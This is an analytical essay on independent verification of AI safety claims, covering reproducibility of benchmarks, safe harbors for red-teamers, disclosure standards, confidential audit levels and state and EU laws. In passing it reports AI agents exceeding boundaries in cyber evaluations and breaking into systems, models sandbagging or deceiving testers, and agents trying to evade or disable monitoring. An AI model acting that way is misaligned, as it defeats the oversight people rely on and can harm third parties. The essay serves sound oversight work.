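- **Question format.** OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires every correct answer. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement.

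The right score depends on the claim being tested, and OpenAI recommends choosing the harness accordingly. Measuring the most a model can do requires the strongest setup that a capable user could realistically assemble, while comparing models fairly requires the same conditions for each. Testing safeguards requires attacking as hard as the relevant adversary would. If scores are still rising as the budget grows, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

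This also limits what a cheap repetition can show. A university team that can afford only a tenth of the developer's budget may find the model weaker than the developer did, but that result shouldn't reassure anyone. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to include at least one run through Codex, its coding agent, so that they don't underestimate its models. This is sensible for measuring capability, but a test run only in the developer's product will share any faults that product has. An outsider would do better to report results from both Codex and a harness built elsewhere.

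Having different people repeat a check is even more valuable for safety claims than for most scientific findings, because a single bad case can be enough to refute a safety claim, and people who speak different languages and think differently will look for it in different places. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outside researchers found after models were released, including ways to bypass safeguards using less widely spoken languages and a way to remove safety training through a developer's commercial fine-tuning service.

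### Protecting the people who test

Anyone who searches for such flaws may break the developer's rules. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of service of leading companies prohibit independent research into most sensitive flaws. They knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist, who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material, repeatedly lost access without warning or explanation. Researchers could also be sued under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protections.

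Longpre and colleagues ask companies for two promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would agree not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. It would treat their testing as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under a "technical safe harbor", it would try not to suspend their accounts, and anyone suspended by mistake could regain access through an open appeal. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, protect users' privacy, avoid harming live systems, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

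The protection that Longpre and colleagues propose depends on what people do, which a court can examine afterwards, so a criminal could not qualify merely by claiming to be a researcher. It covers civil claims by the company but not crimes. Judging conduct afterwards works well for most flaws, because the company can still fix them. It works less well for a request about a biological weapon, where the answer itself may cause harm before a court can act. For such requests it makes more sense to approve researchers beforehand, which Longpre and colleagues also propose. Universities or other trusted bodies would vet them, so that the developer could not exclude its critics.

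Companies have moved some way towards this. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for people who report software flaws, published a standard set of protections that AI companies can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The law remains unclear. The US Copyright Office said that common testing techniques may not break the copyright rule, but Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that this falls short of an exemption and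 that other techniques still carry legal risk.

Researchers also need a place to report the flaws they find. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the 2024 workshop that testers of ordinary software have rules about whom to tell and when, but that his own practice with AI flaws was ad hoc. A flaw in one model can affect every company that builds products on it, so telling only the developer may not be enough. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, proposed a system of "coordinated flaw disclosures", modelled on the one for software, that would verify reports automatically and include a process for settling disputes. According to Freedom to Tinker, the system is meant to handle problems particular to AI, such as complex ethical and safety questions and the lack of a common list of products and weaknesses. A shared system would also help prevent selective reporting,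 since a developer could not leave out a failure that outsiders had already registered.

### What developers disclose

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues propose, lists what a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the developer built and graded the test, the model version and safeguards, the elicitation methods, the scores and their uncertainty, how human experts performed, and how the developer interpreted the results. Under one criterion, the developer should report which results would have changed its conclusion and whether it wrote them down beforehand. A developer that does this has answered in advance the question Mowshowitz asked about Anthropic's weapons threshold.

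Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports that predate the standard, published in spring 2025 for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had chosen unusually detailed reports. By their tally, 16 of 23 criteria were each met in part or in full by at least one report, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying one another. No report met the other seven. All three omitted example questions, full details of the elicitation, and a statement of which results would have proved the conclusions wrong. They let each company comment before settling their assessment.

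A much larger survey, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the problem is general. It collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, the record lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside party had reported a result. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

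Reuel and colleagues found that only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party. In 181 cases, several organisations had reported the same measure, and in 94 of those the scores differed by more than 5%. The comparison did not account for chance, which may explain some of the gaps. Some of the test settings missing from the database may also appear in documents it does not include, since it draws partly on public leaderboards. And the survey covers tests of all kinds, most of them unrelated to catastrophic harm. Even so, it is hard to see how readers could rely on repetition when almost nobody repeats the tests and the published record rarely shows how to.

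OpenAI has shown that a developer can do more to help outsiders repeat its tests. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released code and most of the data for OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. To repeat the tests on OpenAI's own models, outsiders would also need those models' reasoning. OpenAI says it gives evaluators such records where needed, and names METR and the testing group Apollo.

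### Where outsiders cannot repeat the test

A psychologist can recruit new participants long after a study ends, but an AI developer can change or withdraw a model within days. OpenAI replaced the variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that rarely refused SecureBio's screening requests, and the public cannot now test that variant. Changes to how a provider runs a model may also alter its behavior, even if its name stays the same. A developer could keep a fixed copy of each model it makes claims about, give researchers continued access to it, and provide the kind of fingerprint Tang describes to prove that it is the same model. This would cost much less than training the model did. Outsiders could also test the successor, but a good result would not show what harm the earlier model could have done while it was in use.

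Open checks are hardest to carry out on unreleased models. A safe harbor protects people who test products, but it doesn't give them access to models that a company runs only for its own staff. Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would let anyone repeat a test on their own computers, and Longpre and colleagues note that researchers like Meta's Llama models for this reason. But publishing the weights is a poor way to check a model whose safety is in doubt, because nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous.

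Publishing a detailed test question about making a pathogen more dangerous, together with a correct answer, could help an attacker. Publishing harmless questions can also cause problems, because developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not, and a high score then shows only that the model has seen the answers. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for being as transparent as possible about methods while withholding dangerous data and ways around safeguards, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). STREAM allows a developer to leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement. Reed and colleagues add that a single example, redacted if necessary, reveals a lot about how hard a test is while giving away little that should stay secret.

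These compromises are reasonable, but they require readers to take the third party's word, as with a confidential audit. Secure computing methods may eventually let people run a test without seeing its contents. Until then, outsiders will be least able to repeat the tests behind claims about weapons, where a false claim could do the most harm.

Running a test can also be dangerous. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries in evaluations at two outside testing partners. Some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. If specialists can lose control of such a test, it would be reckless to invite anyone interested to repeat it. Most tests of a public chatbot carry no such risk, so this danger justifies restricting only particular tests.

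Nobody can rerun a company's past conduct either, such as the eleven months when Anthropic's filters had a gap that it later disclosed. Outsiders might have noticed the gap sooner if they had sent a fixed set of test requests to the public product every week and published the answers, provided that the gap affected those requests. A technical safe harbor would have helped them, because requests that test such filters can get accounts suspended. Regular public testing is inexpensive, and the developer cannot choose which results to show. But it cannot reveal whether the company monitors its staff's use of unreleased models, or who decided to accept a risk and on what evidence, so someone still has to read the company's records.

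## The case for auditors with confidential access

Companies in many industries let outsiders see confidential information. Financial auditors read their books, and penetration testers, hired to break into their computers, learn where the defences are weak. Both report their conclusions and keep the details secret. Brundage and colleagues want the same arrangement for developers of the most capable AI models. Qualified outsiders would examine the evidence that a developer cannot publish and tell the public whether it supports the developer's claims.

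These auditors would check whether particular claims are true and evaluate the company's systems and practices against a standard. A company can do well on the first and badly on the second. For example, it may truthfully say that it tests its filters once a year, when good practice would be once a month.

The idea comes from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which examines how far developers can make verifiable claims about their systems and how far other people can assess them. According to the paper, a developer earns trust by giving evidence for its claims. The paper also cautions that verifiable claims are not enough, since much depends on laws and their enforcement. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage recalls that he and his co-authors were already proposing outside audits then, and linked them to the danger of an AI arms race. If competing developers can trust each other to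 follow common standards, none of them has to cut corners to keep up.

Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024 after seven years there, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. The nonprofit develops auditing standards and tools and argues for wider use of audits. It plans a few pilot audits but does not want to become an auditing firm. It had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Its donors include an insurer that specialises in AI and current and former employees of leading developers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published on the day of the launch, has several co-authors who work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became common. This is a reason to look hard at the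 parts of the paper's argument that rest on the co-authors' judgement, though not to reject the argument.

### Why publishing more would not be enough

Brundage and colleagues agree that developers could publish more than they do, but they expect confidential evidence to become more important as models improve. One reason is that some evidence concerns unreleased models or includes details that could help attackers. Another is that when several models work on a problem together, the final answer shows little about how they reached it. More capable models may also deceive their testers or deliberately do badly on tests.

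Anthropic makes a similar case in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), citing both the risk of helping malicious actors and commercial secrecy. The public has a much stronger interest in keeping dangerous information from malicious actors than in protecting commercial secrets. A reader of a redacted report cannot tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a way around a filter, a trade secret or an embarrassing result, but an auditor who has read the paragraph can at least say whether it would change the conclusion.

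### From a dangerous capability to a safety claim

Suppose a developer's new model has broken into a well-defended test network without human help, which proves that it has a dangerous capability. The developer still wants to sell the model to the public. It has trained the model to refuse to help with attacks, runs filters that block suspicious requests, and has staff who watch for misuse and close accounts. It claims the product will lead to at most one serious attack a year that would not otherwise have happened.

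An auditor would have to confirm seven things before anyone should rely on this claim. The proposals by Brundage and colleagues supply most of the evidence and methods for doing so, though they do not set out the seven as a single list.

**Elicitation.** The model may be capable of more than the break-in showed, and the safeguards have to handle the most it can do. The auditor needs a version of the model without safeguards, the logs of the developer's tests, and enough computing power to go further than the developer did. They repeat a sample of those tests, then try better tools and longer runs. They also check whether the model is deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging, which may require access to its internal computations. The developer has to agree not to keep the auditor's test tasks or train on them. If the auditor gets the model to break into a network that the developer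 had reported it couldn't, the developer has underestimated the danger and may have built its safeguards for a weaker model.

A **threat model** is an account of who might cause harm and how. The developer in the example has considered criminals who buy a subscription, but the auditor needs a list of every version of the model, including unreleased ones, with a record of who can use each and how the company protects it. A business customer may have a version with weaker filters. Staff may have one with no filters, and a thief who copies the model's weights can run it without any. At least two leading developers have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Harm could also come from the company's own tests. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked business and government websites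 that year while evaluators were testing their hacking ability. An auditor who accepts a threat model that covers only customers would miss this risk, and could draw conclusions about the whole company that are true only of its public product. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error.

A simple test of a model's safeguards counts how often it refuses a fixed list of requests. A real attacker would reword the requests, divide the job between several accounts, or have an agent carry out steps that each look harmless. The auditor therefore needs people at least as skilled as the likely attackers, with time to search for weaknesses and permission to switch off each safeguard and study the others. The evidence is a record of what they tried, how long it took and what got through, and the safeguards fail if even one method works repeatedly.

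The auditor also needs reason to believe that the product will behave in use as it did in the tests. Auditors compare the settings they tested with the ones customers get, check statistically that the model is the same, and look at samples of real use. Even then, the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure results apply much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents, adds more sources of variation. The check fails if the product helps attackers more often in real use than it did in testing, or if there is no good way to compare the two. Auditors' methods are probably weaker for this check than for the others.

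**Monitoring and response.** Some attackers will get past the filters, and staff then have to notice and stop them. The auditor reads alerts and incident reports, stages some misuse without warning the people on duty, and times their response. Kumari reports that OpenAI has tested its monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, some of which involved AI agents trying to evade or disable them. Those tests cover the software, but a staged incident also covers the staff and can expose typical failures, such as an accurate alert that arrives on Saturday and isn't opened until Monday.

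**Company conduct.** The developer may have good rules that its staff do not follow. To check, the auditor chooses some past decisions, traces each through checklists and approval records, and asks staff in different departments what happened. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers practical tools for this work, including interview questions for each role and a rubric for rating how well an organisation follows good practice. The team tried the tools on a company's system for tagging documents and a public agency's system for allocating housing help. Early results were encouraging, though neither organisation resembles a leading AI developer. In the hacking example, the auditor might find that an engineer relaxed a filter after customers complained, and that nobody approved the change.

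An audit can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their products. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to specify, for each conclusion, the model version and safeguards it covers and the changes that would invalidate it. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after each major release or incident. Automatic monitoring would track the settings that change fastest. If the developer lets the hacking model run programs unattended for hours, the old conclusion should lapse, and it would be a failure if salespeople still quoted it. The industry has not agreed how big a change should trigger a new review.

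### How a safety case joins the checks

A safety case starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true. Each smaller claim comes with evidence, a reason the evidence is good enough, and the assumptions behind it. The auditor checks the evidence and whether the main claim follows from the smaller ones.

The developer's argument could run as follows (the numbers are invented). Criminals will make 1,000 serious attempts a year to use the product for attacks they could not otherwise carry out. The safeguards will stop 99% of these, which leaves ten. Monitoring will stop 90% of the ten before they do damage, which leaves one, as claimed.

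Suppose that the people who tested the safeguards were not very skilled, and that real criminals get through 10% of the time instead of 1%. The product then leads to ten attacks a year, even if monitoring works as promised. Or suppose that requests get past the filters because they look harmless, and that the monitoring software looks for the same signs. Monitoring was supposed to catch nine of the ten attempts that got past the filters, but it may then miss nearly all of them. If a thief steals the weights, the calculation does not apply and better filters would not help, because the thief faces neither filters nor monitoring.

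The auditor's doubts combine in a similar way. Let *dᵢ* be the chance that the auditor is wrong about check *i*, and suppose that a mistake on any of the seven makes the main claim false. The chance *D* that the claim is false for one of these reasons then lies between two limits:

max(*dᵢ*) ≤ *D* ≤ *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇

If each of the seven doubts is 5%, *D* is between 5% and 35%, and it is about 30% if the mistakes are independent. If six of the doubts are only 0.1% but the seventh is 20%, *D* is between 20% and 20.6%, so removing the six small doubts would hardly lower it. An auditor with limited time should therefore work on the weakest check, which may well be prediction, rather than do more of the tests that are easy to run.

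One safeguard can sometimes make up for another. Very good monitoring may compensate for a mediocre filter, so the main claim can still be true even if the developer is wrong about the filter. The developer should state in the safety case where it relies on this, so that the auditor can test whether the backup works when the first safeguard fails. Brundage and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop a standard way to combine all this evidence into a judgement about a whole company.

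According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect it.

### Four levels of assurance

"Independently audited" could describe three weeks of testing or several years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The readiness dates are their estimates from January 2026.

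| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Confidence | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several model versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents | The auditor's own capability tests; limited attacks on safeguards; a few interviews | Finds obvious dangers, but relies heavily on the company's word | Possible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of logs; safety cases; decision records; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests; longer attacks; comparing policy with practice | Finds carelessness and selective reporting in the areas sampled, but can miss deliberate deception | Early to mid-2026 |
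| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Finds most concealment, but can miss very sophisticated deception | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; facilities and staff at short notice | Several independent teams; surprise inspections; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Holds even if the company tries hard to cheat, but can miss entirely new ways of cheating | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

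They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the leading edge, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They designed AAL-4 for arms control uses, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

The developer of the hacking model could not support its claim with an AAL-1 audit. An auditor at that level could test the model and attack the safeguards to some extent, but would have to take the company's word for most of what happens after an alert and for whether staff follow the rules. An AAL-2 auditor could test all seven parts of the argument, though only by sampling, and would still assume that the company is not deliberately deceiving them.

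AAL-1 audits already exist. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first. Parts of AAL-2 are also in place. In October 2026 Anthropic began to give a METR team "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI agreed to let four groups of assessors see things such as unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on their task. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of partners but wrote that the access falls short of what the company's chief executive had promised. Each OpenAI group will study a limited topic, whereas an AAL-2 audit has a lead auditor who combines the evidence and takes responsibility for the whole audit. AAL-2 looks achievable, but an agreement to start work does not show that anyone has reached it.

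AAL-3 and AAL-4 are further off. At those levels, auditors need to know that nobody has hidden a model from them. That means accounting for how the company uses its computing power, and the tools for doing so are immature. In January, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, and the dates they gave for both assumed significant investment would begin soon.

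One estimate puts the cost of an AAL-1 audit at roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million or more, while the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These figures are very uncertain. A $1 million audit pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a $1 billion loss by more than a tenth of a percentage point, so the fee is a poor reason to skip an audit of a dangerous system. Time is a bigger difficulty, because a developer may replace a model before a months-long audit of it is finished. This is a good reason to audit the company as well as the model, since findings about how staff respond to alerts, unlike findings about what the old model could do, may still be true for the next model.

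The levels are based on judgement, like the independence tables in IEC 61508. Nobody has yet measured how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit.

### Too few standards and too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most capable AI systems. When critics said that OpenAI had given its assessors too little access, the company replied that there were no standards for evaluators who work inside a developer, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators that AVERI helped found, has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as evaluators' independence, access and what they may publish. Brundage calls it a "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed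 gold standard.

Without an outside standard, an auditor can still investigate whether the filters stop 99% of skilled attacks. Judging whether 99% is good enough is harder, because the auditor may have little to measure it against except the company's own policy. Companies that promise less will then find it easier to pass.

Companies may try to satisfy a detailed standard instead of reducing the risk, and standards usually take years to revise while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues propose setting lasting goals and updating the methods often. They would put a nonprofit in charge, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron accounting scandal. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would be very useful, because if two competent teams read the same files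 and disagree about the hacking model, the verdict depends on which team the developer hired.

Qualified auditors are also scarce. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (October 2026) described the industry as turning to "a handful of small third-party groups", most of them nonprofits. Kahn notes that people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers who investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face had so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

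Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" drawn from accounting firms, penetration testing firms, AI safety nonprofits and universities could fill the gap. This should work fairly well for checking records, security and staff conduct, because many professionals already do similar work. It will help less with elicitation and prediction, in which few people anywhere have experience. A small pool of auditors also makes shared mistakes more likely. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could affect the assessment of both. Training more auditors takes time, and Brundage worries that too much demand too soon would produce "zillions of low-grade audits".

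### Trusting a conclusion without the evidence

Someone who relies on a confidential audit has to trust the auditor instead of the developer, and that trust can be misplaced. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl points to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, took their business elsewhere if an agency was too strict, and got the safest rating for bundles that did not deserve it. The ratings did harm because people took risks they might have avoided without them.

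Even an honest audit can reassure people too much. The public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less, a difference they call the "expectations gap". An AI developer could benefit from the same confusion by advertising that its product has passed an independent audit, even if the auditor spent only three weeks on it and accepted most of the company's statements without checking them.

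Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report state the audit's level, what it covered, what it left out and why. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full text, and the public would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, adds that evaluators should control what they publish and describe the access they had. It also asks developers to bring in several organisations and let them say where they disagree. Published disagreements would especially help outsiders, who could see which conclusions are in doubt without seeing the confidential evidence.

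Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about private data without revealing the data. For example, a company might prove that the model customers use is the one the auditor tested. The method still needs too much computing power for large models, and it only works for precisely defined statements, so it couldn't be used to prove that a threat model includes every likely route to harm.

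A more practical safeguard is to let a second auditor with the same access repeat the important steps. This keeps some of the benefit of scientific reproduction, although only a few people can take part. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could choose which audits to repeat, and could withdraw the credentials of auditors who do bad work. The public would have to trust that body, but would no longer depend on a single auditor that the developer picked.

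None of this forces a developer to act on an auditor's findings. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". If the auditor of the hacking model reports that its safeguards fail, the developer can fix them, dispute the finding or release the product anyway.

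## Voluntary assessment or legal duty

Few laws require outside checks of AI developers' safety claims, so a developer can usually decide whether to invite an assessor, which one, and how much to show them. The industry has argued that this arrangement is right for now. Many legislators and researchers, and recently some developers, want the law to decide instead.

### The developers' case for choosing

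The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, makes the developers' case most fully in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It argues that outsiders can complement a company's own safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know the system and its development far better.

Access also carries a security risk. Some tests need a version of the model with fewer safeguards, so the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show that they can protect what they see, and to see only what they need. The report also cites a shortage of assessors and technical standards, which makes it hard to compare one assessor's results with another's.

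The Frontier Model Forum sees three uses for outsiders:

- **Confirming the developer's work.** Assessors rerun the developer's tests, review their design, or trace the reasoning from the results to the conclusion. They might find that a test about pathogens measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, or that a hacking exercise mostly rewards puzzle-solving. Reruns usually concentrate on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold.
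- **Testing by other methods.** Assessors choose their own tests, as METR and Apollo Research do, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would.
- **Adding expertise.** Biologists or professional hackers help the developer design its own tests. This can improve the tests a great deal, but it is not an independent check, since the experts have helped to make the evidence.

The Forum thinks that some targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any danger threshold, while a model near one might also need testing by other methods. Matching the check to the stakes is sensible, but the developer judges how close its model is to the threshold. If it underestimates the model, it will also skip the extra testing that could have exposed the mistake.

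The other reasons justify designing checks carefully, but they do not show that the developer should decide whether a check happens. Staff can also share their knowledge with an assessor required by law. The security risk is much the same whether the assessment is voluntary or mandatory, and vetting the assessor reduces it in both cases. The most serious reason is that the methods are immature, because a law could fix a bad method in place for years. But developers use the same methods in their own tests, so this is also a reason to want a second opinion.

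### Whether silence gives a careless developer away

A legal duty may be unnecessary, according to one economic argument. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that companies with good news will disclose it voluntarily, and that buyers will then take silence as bad news.

Suppose products have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each seller knows its score and can prove it. If nobody discloses, buyers assume every product scores 50, the average. Sellers that score above 50 then gain by proving their scores. Buyers now know that the remaining sellers score between 0 and 50, so they assume 25, and sellers with scores from 25 to 50 disclose theirs too. This continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

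By this argument, AI developers with good evidence will invite outsiders to check it so that others believe it, and customers will avoid developers who do not invite such checks. How well this works depends on whether the argument's conditions hold.

One condition is that people can verify what a company discloses. In the model, a seller can stay silent but cannot lie without being caught. AI developers' claims often don't meet this condition, because readers cannot confirm which AI model the developer tested or how many other tests it ran. Outside checkers can supply some of that proof, so by this argument honest developers have a reason to hire them even if no law requires it.

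Buyers must also know what a company is withholding. A developer that publishes no result for some test may have a bad result, or may never have run the test. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this kind of uncertainty in 1985. If a share π of developers have run the test and readers cannot tell which, disclosure stops at a cut-off score *x*, where a developer does equally well by speaking or staying silent. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1:

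*x* = (√(1 − π) − (1 − π)) / π

If half of the developers have run the test, those that scored below about 41 out of 100 stay silent. Readers treat a silent developer that scored 5 as if it had scored 41, because they cannot distinguish it from developers with no result. Even when 90% have run the test, the cut-off is 24. In AI, companies use some models only internally, so readers often do not know that a model exists and cannot hold silence about it against anyone.

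Even well-informed buyers will press sellers to prevent a harm only if they care about it. A company choosing a coding assistant wants one that will not delete its files, but it has much less reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help a stranger attack a hospital. Market pressure is therefore weakest when the victims are neither the seller nor the buyer, as in most of the catastrophes that safety claims are about.

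A law can strengthen this pressure without making outside checks mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to state how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. Readers no longer have to guess whether a developer used outside evaluators, because one that used none must say so.

### What companies have promised the White House

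In 2023, seven AI companies promised to test their systems before release and to have independent experts do part of the testing, according to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a similar promise. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the signatories as Donald Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia.

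The Accord calls for internal and external auditors to assess companies' safety. The Associated Press, in its report on the signing, also lists a committee of the company's board among the assessors. The Accord leaves room for later regulation, but it is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. AP reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

A chief executive's public promise still has some force, because breaking it would be embarrassing and would give legislators an argument for a law. But the company could hire a lenient auditor for a brief review and truthfully say it had kept its word.

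### The case for compulsion

Supporters of a legal duty start from the fact that a false claim harms the developer less than it harms everyone else. In the earlier example, a check was worth 4.45 to society but only 0.40 to the developer, who would therefore skip it if it had to pay 1. A fine larger than 0.60 for skipping the check would make the check worthwhile for the developer, provided it was certain to pay the fine. If regulators caught only one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed 6. That is still far below the loss of 100 from a false claim, so a company can be able to pay a fine large enough to enforce the duty even if it may not be able to cover its liability for a catastrophe.

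If the law requires all developers to have their safety claims independently checked, careful developers don't lose customers to rivals that skip the check. This works only in countries where the law applies.

Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but its policy of February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change seems more like a response to competition than bad faith, which supports the case for a rule that applies to all developers. The same policy also introduced the risk reports that METR has since reviewed, so voluntary policies can become more open to outside scrutiny too.

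Legislatures change their minds too. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which had not yet been tested in court, with a version based on notifying people. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". But a legislature has to vote publicly to repeal a duty, while a company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes.

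Some developers now accept part of the case for a legal duty. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government-licensed checkers, compared their proposals in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and argued that government should be able to block or deter a model's deployment if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risk. OpenAI proposed giving government an advisory role and letting developers hire their own auditors. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its 2025 report no longer fully reflects what its members want.

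### What the laws require

The laws below cover developers of very large models, which they identify mainly by the number of computing operations used in training.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations; the strictest duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; state how far outside evaluators were involved | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
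| New York RAISE Act | Developers of similar size | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Evaluate and attack their own models; reduce serious risks; report incidents | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

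The penalties differ more than the duties do. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, New York's $1 million penalty is about half an hour's revenue, while the EU limit is $600 million. A large company could treat the New York penalty as a small business expense.

The California and New York laws do not require an independent audit, but SB 315 in Illinois does. The state's legislature passed the bill shortly before two members of Congress published a draft federal law in June 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies the audit requirement as the main difference between SB 315 and the other two state laws.

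Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek a certificate, and would have received some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. This would have rewarded certification instead of fining developers who went without it. But if a careless certifier approved an unsafe model, the developer would still have received that protection, and victims would have found it harder to win compensation. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors, rules on their conduct, and a way to report auditors who broke those rules. It would not have required developers to hire an auditor.

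Other states have been cautious about licensed checkers. Fathom reports that Virginia ordered a formal study of the idea in April 2026 and that Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May.

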